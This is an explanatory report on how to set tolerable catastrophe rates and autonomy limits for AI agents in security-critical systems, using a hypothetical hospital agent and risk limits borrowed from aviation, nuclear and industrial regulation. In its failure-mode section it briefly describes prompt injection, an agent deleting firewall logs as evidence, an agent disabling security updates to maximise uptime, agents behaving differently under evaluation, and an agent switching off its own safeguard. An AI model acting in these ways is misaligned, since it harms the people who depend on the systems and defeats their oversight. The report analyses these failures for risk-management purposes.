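# Acceptable catastrophic risk and limits on autonomy for AI agents in security-critical systems

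## What is a probabilistic agent, and what counts as a catastrophic failure?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) picks the next step of a task and ordinary software carries that step out. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers. Agents also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

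One reason for the caution is that an agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task. The model in a probabilistic agent chooses actions by sampling, or drawing them partly at random, so an engineer can describe its behaviour only with probabilities. Anyone who wants to put such an agent in charge of something important has to decide the highest rate of disasters that the benefit would justify, and whether anyone can show that the agent's true rate is that low. If nobody can, the alternative is to limit what the agent is able to do, whatever the model chooses. Some people argue that no rate would be low enough for certain uses.

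### How an agent works

Take an invented case. A regional hospital network has an agent that installs patches, manages staff accounts and edits firewall rules. It takes 2,000 privileged actions a day, that is, actions that an ordinary user's account could not perform. Each action comes out of the same loop:

1. A program assembles a text: the agent's instructions, the current job, the list of available tools, any documents it has looked up, and the results of earlier steps.
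2. The model extends that text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one).
3. The program reads the model's output as an action, such as a call to the firewall tool with a particular rule.
4. The tool runs the action under the agent's credentials and returns a result.
5. The program adds the result to the text and starts again.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write the loop as

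$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

where $S_r$ is everything the agent has available in round $r$, $Y_r$ the model's output, $A_r$ the action, $O_r$ what comes back, and $S_{r+1}$ the starting point of the next round. Small differences grow in this loop. One of their examples is a database query that selects records whose status is "active", against one that selects "active" or "pending". The two differ by a few tokens, but they return different records, and every later round starts from those records.

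The model only produces text, and the credentials in step 4 determine what that text can do. If the hospital agent wrongly concludes that a server is obsolete, someone gets a mistaken report if the agent has read-only access, but an agent with administrator rights can switch the server off. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. The hospital agent would be at roughly the third, where an agent plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results by itself.

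### Sampling, run-to-run variation and sensitivity to inputs

People who call an agent "non-deterministic" may mean any of three properties. An engineer can remove two of them, and the one that remains matters most for safety.

Random sampling is a setting. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

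The program then draws a token at random with those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often lower-ranked tokens come up. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy support agent with four possible next steps: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The agent therefore denies the request in about one run in fifty, even though denial has the lowest score. The chance of denial falls to about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at a temperature of 2. At temperature zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token.

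Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a test on Qwen3-235B, an open model. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 continued with "New York City".

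The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the model's scores very slightly. Where two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them. Each token is input for the next, so the two texts may stay different from that point on.

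Engineers can fix this by rewriting the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers matched. The rewritten routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a 61.5% loss of throughput, but 61.5% is the increase in time, and the loss of throughput is about 38%. That paper calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, which seems right. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has already built on the method.

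For agents, though, setting the temperature to zero does little on its own to make runs repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software bugs. Success rates differed between identical evaluations even at temperature zero. That setting never reduced the variance, and for one model the variance rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. Output length probably contributes, because agents write a lot of text and earlier work cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that longer outputs vary more between runs. Tools also add variation. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a connection from timing out.

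An agent can also act differently on two requests that a person would treat as equivalent. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave agents about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions, all with the correct answer unchanged. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agent's answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of layout, order or irrelevant context did. Run-to-run noise can't easily explain that gap, since noise affects both kinds of edit. In a follow-up on one further model, the agent's first action usually stayed the same and its reasoning drifted from the second step onward, so a check on the first action would have missed the divergence. The gap may overstate the effect, because most of the models were small, the tasks were mathematics and question answering, and a small model from the Qwen family wrote the paraphrases. For models outside that family, the gap was 11.1 points.

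Current frontier models have the problem too, to very different degrees. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 25 office tasks from banking, consulting and law and 25 tasks that involve several software tools. Each test altered either the request, the written procedure, the carried-over context or the description of a tool. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the office tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the tool tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score on the office tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although Flash had done slightly better on the unaltered versions. These figures overstate pure sensitivity, because some of the edits removed needed information or inserted false information, and because each model ran each task only once with sampling on. But among the five models with a full breakdown, the most damaging kind of edit on the office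 tasks was adding irrelevant material, which does not change the right answer.

Now suppose the hospital runs the agent at temperature zero, with batch-independent serving and a model version that never changes. It would need a supplier that allows this, since the Kimi models in Xu and colleagues' test accept only a temperature of 1. With these settings, the agent is a mathematical function $f$, so the same text always produces the same action. Engineers can replay an incident exactly, and when they find a bad response they can check that a fix has removed it.

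But the agent almost never receives the same text twice. Timestamps change, so do log entries, and one administrator writes "disable accounts unused since March" where another writes "deactivate anyone with no logins since March". The agent might spare the account that the laboratory system runs under in the first case and disable it in the second, and it would do so every single time. Determinism makes both outcomes repeatable without making either one predictable to somebody who has only seen the other. The failure probability survives with a new meaning:

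$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) \text{ is a failure}]$$

Here $D$ is the stream of inputs that the hospital's network actually produces, and the chance lies entirely in which input comes next.

### What counts as catastrophic

A system is security-critical if its compromise or misuse can cause severe harm to people, essential services or large organisations. The hospital's login server qualifies because every clinician needs it to reach patients' records, but the page with the canteen menu does not.

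A catastrophic failure is an event that causes severe harm and that nobody can undo in time to matter. Deleting a patient database disrupts a hospital for an afternoon if staff can load an hour-old copy, but it is catastrophic if the agent deletes the copies as well. For the hospital agent, the catastrophe is the loss of clinical systems for days, which means no records, test results, scans or electronic drug orders. Technicians may eventually recover every file, but that doesn't help a patient who needed treatment on the second day.

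Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are rare but very harmful, and averages are bad at showing it. Suppose one agent interrupts clinical systems for a minute every day, which adds up to about six hours a year. Another works perfectly except that once in twenty years it takes the systems down for five days, which also averages six hours a year. The first agent would annoy staff, but the second would probably pass any trial that lasted a few months.

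### Error, manipulation and the wrong goal

A catastrophe at the hospital could start in three ways.

The agent could make an honest error: nobody interferes, the instructions are sensible, and it still does the wrong thing. Perhaps an out-of-date inventory lists the laboratory's server as retired, and the agent shuts it down. Errors like this tend to arrive without warning. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on a task and then failed on the altered version. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 it first went wrong by accepting a corrupted value and carrying it forward. Subtle faults can also do more damage than obvious ones. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description cut success by 21 points, while removing a tool altogether cut it by about 5. A missing tool is conspicuous, whereas a false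 description triggers no error message. (Each of those figures rests on 19 cases, so the exact sizes mean little.)

An attacker could manipulate the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that installs patches and has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys the evidence. An outsider can get a similar result through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

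The agent could also pursue a goal that the operator did not set. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. The agent has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and uptime is high. More capable models should make fewer slips, but there is no obvious reason for them to find fewer shortcuts of this kind. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case passing a test would be weak evidence against this kind of failure.

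The three kinds of failure can look alike afterwards, since the hospital sees only a dead server or an empty log, but they recur differently. Honest errors occur at some rate during ordinary work. An agent with the wrong goal will tend to repeat the failure whenever it gets the same opportunity. An attacker searches for inputs that make the agent fail. A deterministic agent is, if anything, easier to attack, because someone with access to a copy can test inputs on it until one works.

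### From one action to a year of actions

At 2,000 actions a day the hospital agent takes 730,000 a year. Suppose each action causes the catastrophe with probability $p$, independently of the others. One action goes well with probability $1-p$, and $n$ in a row go well with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at 730,000, this comes to about 52%, so an agent that gets 99.9999% of its actions right is more likely than not to take down the hospital within a year.

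| Chance of catastrophe per action | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.73 | 52% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0073 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00073 | 0.07% |

The actions don't need to be equally dangerous. As long as they are independent and each risk is small, the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the total risk, so $p$ can stand for the average. But the average can make the agent seem safer than it is. Most of the 2,000 daily actions are things like resetting a password, which couldn't bring down clinical systems. If only ten a day could, an average risk of one in a million across all 2,000 means those ten each have a one in 5,000 chance of going catastrophically wrong.

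Independence is the shakier assumption. Suppose the current version of the model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes a catastrophe on one action in 10,000, and that without the flaw it never causes one. The average is again one in a million per action, but the chance of a catastrophe within the year is now about 1%, far below 52%. If the flaw is present, however, the hospital has its first catastrophe after about five days on average, much sooner than the formula suggests, and the next one follows just as quickly unless somebody finds the cause. Every other hospital running the same version also has the flaw (a common-cause failure). If the supplier ships a new version every month, and each has its own 1% chance of such a flaw, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises to about 11%.

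With the same average rate, the yearly risk could be 52%, 11% or 1%, depending on how the failures are related, and the hospital can't tell from the average which of these it faces. Some catastrophes also result from a combination of actions. Opening a port in the firewall for a contractor is routine, and so is leaving a former employee's account active until the end of the month. If the agent does both in the same week, an intruder may be able to get in, even though a reviewer who checked each action separately would have approved both.

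## What rates of catastrophe do other dangerous industries accept?

Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have set numerical limits on how often a catastrophe may happen, and so have the people responsible for nuclear weapons. A limit from the middle of the range would allow the hospital agent about 1.4 catastrophic actions in every 10 billion. The choice of limit matters a good deal because the industries measure different things and arrived at their numbers in different ways.

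### Civil aviation

The best-known limit on catastrophic failure is aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. It applies to a single "failure condition", meaning one particular way an airliner's systems can fail, such as losing all control of the elevators. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets lower probability limits for more harmful failures. EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses the same terms.

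| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

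British officials worked out the last figure for Concorde and the rules that followed it. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse than that, so all its system faults together could cause one severe accident in 10 million hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft at once. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

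$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours before retirement, a single failure condition that causes a crash once in a billion hours would cause an expected 0.06 crashes over the life of the fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause six. The tolerated rate of crashes from all system faults is therefore closer to one in 10 million hours, and one in a billion is the limit for each fault. A hospital that adopted the one-in-a-billion limit for an agent would have to decide whether it applies to each of the many ways the agent could disable the hospital or to all of them combined.

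The FAA adds that its numbers are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. An agent with administrator rights and no safeguard between it and the servers would break this single-failure rule regardless of its estimated failure rate.

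The FAA regulates some equipment without calculating how likely it is to fail. Evacuations vary so much that the agency can't define scenarios for calculating how often emergency exits would fail when needed, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. For wheel brakes, a separate rule requires that a single failure no more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. The agency considers this safe enough without an analysis of when or how often brakes fail. The brake rule is a precedent for limiting what an AI agent can do when nobody can say how often it will go wrong.

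### Nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors

In January 1968, an American B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. The fire destroyed all four bombs and scattered radioactive material, but caused no nuclear explosion. In March, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the US military to the Atomic Energy Commission, issued two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), an introduction by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, gives the wording. In normal storage and operation, the chance may not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime, which can be 30 years or more. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, it may not exceed one in a million per accident.

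Walske had been worried that earlier specifications set the probability of an accidental detonation at one in a million without making clear whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. If it meant per weapon, an arsenal of roughly 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of an accidental detonation, which no one in authority would have accepted. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance for the arsenal falls to one in 100,000. The Concorde officials had started with a tolerable total and divided it up, whereas here the total for the arsenal was derived from the limit per weapon.

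According to Wolfgang, it is almost impossible to verify that a subsystem fails only once in a million accidents, because the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons programme would ever make. Designers instead put two safety subsystems in series and aim for a failure probability of one in 1,000 for each. The combined probability is one in a million if the two fail independently.

The engineers at Sandia also came to distrust very small calculated probabilities and looked for designs whose behaviour in a fire they could predict and demonstrate. Wolfgang describes the resulting principles. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon. The arming signal is unlike anything that occurs in nature or in a commercial power supply. A component the weapon needs in order to explode is built to fail in a fire before the barriers do. Older weapons that fell short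 of the new standards stayed on alert until 1990.

In its 1986 policy on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the maximum added risk is about 5 in 10 million a year.

Calculating radiation doses to people nearby takes a lot of work, so the regulator also uses simpler objectives. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. The policy also proposed a stricter guideline of once in a million years for a large release. Core damage can be more frequent because a containment building still separates a melted core from the public. Similarly, a hospital could tolerate more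 mistaken server shutdowns than multi-day outages, but only if the agent cannot access its recovery systems.

### Why the limit falls as the number of deaths rises

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Health and Safety Executive, 2001) covers all workplace hazards in Britain and sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The upper limit of tolerable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed "in the wider interest of society". A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either. The upper limits rarely affect decisions in practice. In 1999–2000, for example, a construction worker's risk of death was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

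Limits of this kind do not depend on how many people die together. Suppose 50,000 people depend on the hospital network and an outage lasting several days would kill 50 of them. Each person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an outage. If there were one outage every ten years, each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year, right at the limit for the public, even though 50 people would die every decade.

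HSE therefore has a separate criterion for mass deaths. It considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is estimated to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. In the hospital example, this limit is 500 times stricter than the one based on individual risk.

The figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had a cluster of hazardous installations. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on that level of risk. It warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, so using it for a hospital's computers is an analogy.

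One way to extend the criterion to other death tolls is to hold the expected number of deaths per year constant. Fifty deaths in 5,000 years is one death per century on average, so an accident that killed 500 would be tolerable once in 50,000 years. Under stricter Dutch planning guidance, the tolerable frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. This rule treats one disaster that kills 500 as worse than ten that kill 50 each. That is a reasonable position, since a very large accident can overwhelm the services that would otherwise help the survivors. But a government following the rule could spend more to prevent the single disaster than to prevent the same number of deaths in smaller accidents.

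The acceptable limit can also depend on whether the risk already exists. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the occupants' risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses is cheap, while making an existing plant safer can be very expensive. A hospital still deciding whether to install an agent is in much the same position as the planners, which is a reason for a stricter limit than the one for Canvey Island.

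### Reducing risk below the limit

In Britain, an operator that meets the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The operator may leave out a precaution only if this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit. HSE explains that a precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

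Suppose the hospital values the harm of a catastrophe at £200 million and estimates the chance at one in 10,000 a year. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. A safeguard that removed nine-tenths of the risk would be worth £18,000 a year. The hospital would have to buy it for £15,000 and probably for £30,000, but not for £5 million. (The courts have set no fixed ratio.)

Some precautions for agents take almost no effort. If the hospital agent never needs to delete backups, an administrator can withdraw that permission in a few minutes, and the hospital should do so whatever the failure rate turns out to be. HSE likewise expects operators to start with recognised good practice, regardless of specific risk estimates. That makes the duty useful for agents, whose failure rates are hard to estimate. The framework is 25 years old but still in force. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework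 to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

### Failures per demand, per hour and per year

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the levels are based on the chance that it fails when needed. For equipment that acts more often or all the time, they are based on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

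| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A shutdown valve at level 2 may fail as often as one time in 100 when needed. That is far more often than aviation's one in a billion, but the valve is rarely needed. If a dangerous leak happens once in ten years, the leak and a failed valve coincide only once in 1,000 years. This reduction doesn't apply to a controller that runs all the time. One dangerous failure in a million hours is one every 114 years.

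An operator can learn very little about an agent's risk from its success rate per task without knowing how many tasks it does. An agent that causes a catastrophe once in a million tasks is very safe if it does ten tasks a year. As the previous section showed, the hospital agent has a 52% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year at the same rate, because it takes 730,000 actions in that time.

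Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate a failure rate only for random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. The standard treats software bugs as design mistakes and prescribes how people write, review and test code to prevent them. The FAA similarly reserves its probability figures for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex electronics and software, it also relies on development assurance, which means disciplined checks on requirements, design and code.

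A bad decision by a language model is more like a software bug than a worn-out relay, so an engineer can't simply apply the standard's hardware figures to it. Limits on the accident itself transfer better, because an accident that kills 50 people does the same harm whether a valve or a program caused it.

### Security standards usually have no failure rate

Around 1969, engineers at Sandia tried to set a probability target for accidents that scatter plutonium. They concluded that any target strict enough for the public would put intolerable constraints on weapon design. They had particular trouble with deliberate unauthorised acts, and they abandoned the exercise. Unlike a relay failure, sabotage happens at a time and in a way that someone chooses.

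Computer security mostly avoids setting an acceptable failure rate and instead grades defences by the attacker they should stop. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. The lowest protects against casual or accidental misuse, the second against a deliberate attacker with simple means and generic skills, the third against one with sophisticated means and specialist knowledge, and the fourth against one who also has extensive resources and strong motivation. None of the levels specifies a rate of break-ins, such as one per 1,000 years. A hospital that asks for both a maximum failure rate and a security level therefore can't combine them into a single measure of risk.

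Cryptography is the exception, because its designers do calculate probabilities against a deliberate attacker. Suppose an attacker tries $2^{80}$ keys, about a million billion billion, against a cipher with a random 128-bit key. If guessing is the only possible attack, the chance of success is

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-48} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-15}$$

Cryptographers call a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length as keys get longer. They can calculate an attacker's chance of success because the defender chooses the key at random and keeps it secret, so no guess is better than any other. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no shortcut that avoids guessing. A language model has no such secret key, and an attacker who words an instruction cleverly can do much better than one who picks words at random.

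### How safety standards treat machine learning

IEC 61508 contains very little about AI. The 2010 edition of its software part lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among possible design techniques and recommends against it at levels 2, 3 and 4. That entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults, not machine learning in general. But the standard's methods depend on engineers being able to write down what the software should do and then check the code against it. Nobody writes the billions of numbers inside a language model by hand, and reviewing them would not reveal what the model will do.

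ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. For the first, existing safety standards are enough. For the second, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. For the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also considers what the AI is used for, since a model that makes decisions inside a safety system needs far stronger evidence than one that an engineer uses at the design stage.

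On present evidence, a general-purpose language model that controls hospital servers would probably belong in the third class. ISO and IEC have been developing a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the report's descriptions into requirements.

Aviation regulators are further along, though with a narrower kind of AI. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which concentrate on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The US regulator's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models that finish training before they enter service from models that keep learning in use. The hospital agent could fall into the first group, which is easier to assure, if its supplier froze the model, though its inputs would still change every day.

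### Proposed thresholds for AI

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies should adopt limits like those in aviation and nuclear power, and compares two kinds. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, it might forbid a model from raising by more than a set number of percentage points the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold specifies an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards, such as finding and exploiting software flaws by itself. Risk thresholds are more principled because they refer to the harm that people care about, but capability thresholds are easier to check. A company can test whether a model has an ability, but it has to guess how many criminals would use it.

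They recommended using both. A company would decide on a tolerable risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then base its decisions mostly on those capabilities. They thought regulators would ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the tolerable risk, since a company that sets its own is deciding how much danger other people should face. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) similarly starts with a stated risk tolerance and translates it into indicators that a company can measure and the safeguards that each level of those indicators should trigger.

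The rules that governments have adopted since then do not set a tolerable frequency. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do, but need not include estimates of risk. California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. That threshold is almost the same as in the British criterion for industrial sites, but California sets no frequency limit comparable to Britain's "once in 5,000 years".

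All of this concerns the companies that develop models. None of it gives an acceptable rate of catastrophe for a hospital that wants to install an agent, so the hospital has to derive its own.

### A limit for the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital decides that one catastrophe in 10,000 years is tolerable. If $F$ is the tolerable frequency per year and $n$ the number of actions per year, an agent without other safeguards may fail catastrophically with probability

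$$p = \frac{F}{n} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{730{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

per action, or about 1.4 times in 10 billion. An agent that failed once in a billion actions would miss the limit by a factor of seven. Whether testing could ever demonstrate such a rate is a separate problem.

The other industries' limits give a range of answers if the agent runs all year round.

| Limit | Catastrophes per year | Catastrophes per action |
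|---|---|---|
| Aviation, all system faults together | 1 in 1,140 | 1.2 in 1 billion |
| UK industrial site, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 2.7 in 10 billion |
| US reactor, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 10 billion |
| Aviation, one failure condition | 1 in 114,000 | 1.2 in 100 billion |
| US reactor, large release (1986 guideline) | 1 in 1 million | 1.4 in 1 trillion |

One in 10,000 seems a sensible limit for an outage that might kill 50 people. It is twice as strict as the British limit for an existing chemical site, and the hospital can still decline to use the agent. But the method behind the Concorde figure could give a much looser limit. If hospitals like this one already lost their clinical systems for days once in 50 years (an invented figure), and the agent were allowed a tenth of that rate, it could cause one outage every 500 years, or 2.7 per billion actions. That method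 assumes present performance is good enough, which was fairly reasonable for airliners in the 1960s but is harder to defend for hospital computer security.

The limit per action also depends on how many actions are dangerous. If only ten of the 2,000 daily actions could cause the catastrophe, and something outside the model guarantees that the others can't, the limit for each of those ten is about one failure in 36 million.

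A backup safeguard relaxes the limit further. If a separate system would stop or reverse 999 out of 1,000 catastrophic actions, the agent could attempt one catastrophic action in every 7 million or so actions, or about one every ten years. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the agent and the safeguard fail independently, as with the paired subsystems in a warhead. They are not independent if the agent can log in to the safeguard and switch it off.

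If 1,000 hospital networks each met the limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, there would be one somewhere about once a decade. But if they all ran the same model, one flaw could disable many of them in the same week. Twenty simultaneous outages would kill about 1,000 people on the earlier assumption. If the British criterion is extended in proportion, that would be tolerable only once in 100,000 years. Only the supplier or a regulator could meet or check that limit. No single hospital could, because the risk depends on how many others bought the same product.

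## How often do current agents do serious damage without being attacked?

If the hospital tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years, its agent can be allowed at most one catastrophic action in about 7 billion. No one has published a measurement of how often a current agent causes catastrophes in ordinary use. Researchers have measured how often agents fail at everyday tasks, collected users' reports of damage, and counted how often agents under test take harmful actions that nobody requested. The lowest rate among the results below is about one in 1,600 tasks, for suspicious behaviour that may have been mostly harmless.

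### Reliability on everyday tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. It compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with reformatted data, and with faults injected into a fifth of the tool calls.

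They calculated 12 scores in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy before and after a disturbance. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, and how much harm that does.

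If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The group wanted to measure reliability separately from ability, so five failures also score 1, and a high score doesn't mean that an agent is capable.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. The newest models improved in two ways that matter for safety. Their confidence matched their average success rate more closely, and the most capable ones broke far fewer rules. On GAIA, however, models did not get better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong. If the hospital agent can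 accurately estimate that it is right 95% of the time but can't identify which 5% of its decisions are wrong, it can't determine when to call an administrator.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has some of the same weakness:

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

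Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for the worst, so an agent that commits the worst violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of them. Serious violations were rare in the tests, but the 26 customer-service tasks gave only 130 ordinary runs per model. An agent that caused a catastrophe once in 10,000 tasks would have about a 99% chance of completing 130 runs without causing one.

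Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which five of the group's members wrote for the US standards agency NIST, says that autonomous work in critical infrastructure would probably require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability and that no current agent comes close. Even at 99.999% per action, the hospital agent would make a mistake every 50 days. The hospital could accept that if nearly all the mistakes were trivial, but a success rate doesn't show whether they are.

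### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

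The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. At its 80% horizon, an agent still fails one task in five, which is 200,000 times a failure rate of one in a million.

It might seem possible to follow the curve down to shorter tasks until the failure rate is low enough. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. The kind of curve that METR uses then gives, for a failure rate $q$ on tasks of length $t$,

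$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{t}{16 \text{ hours}}$$

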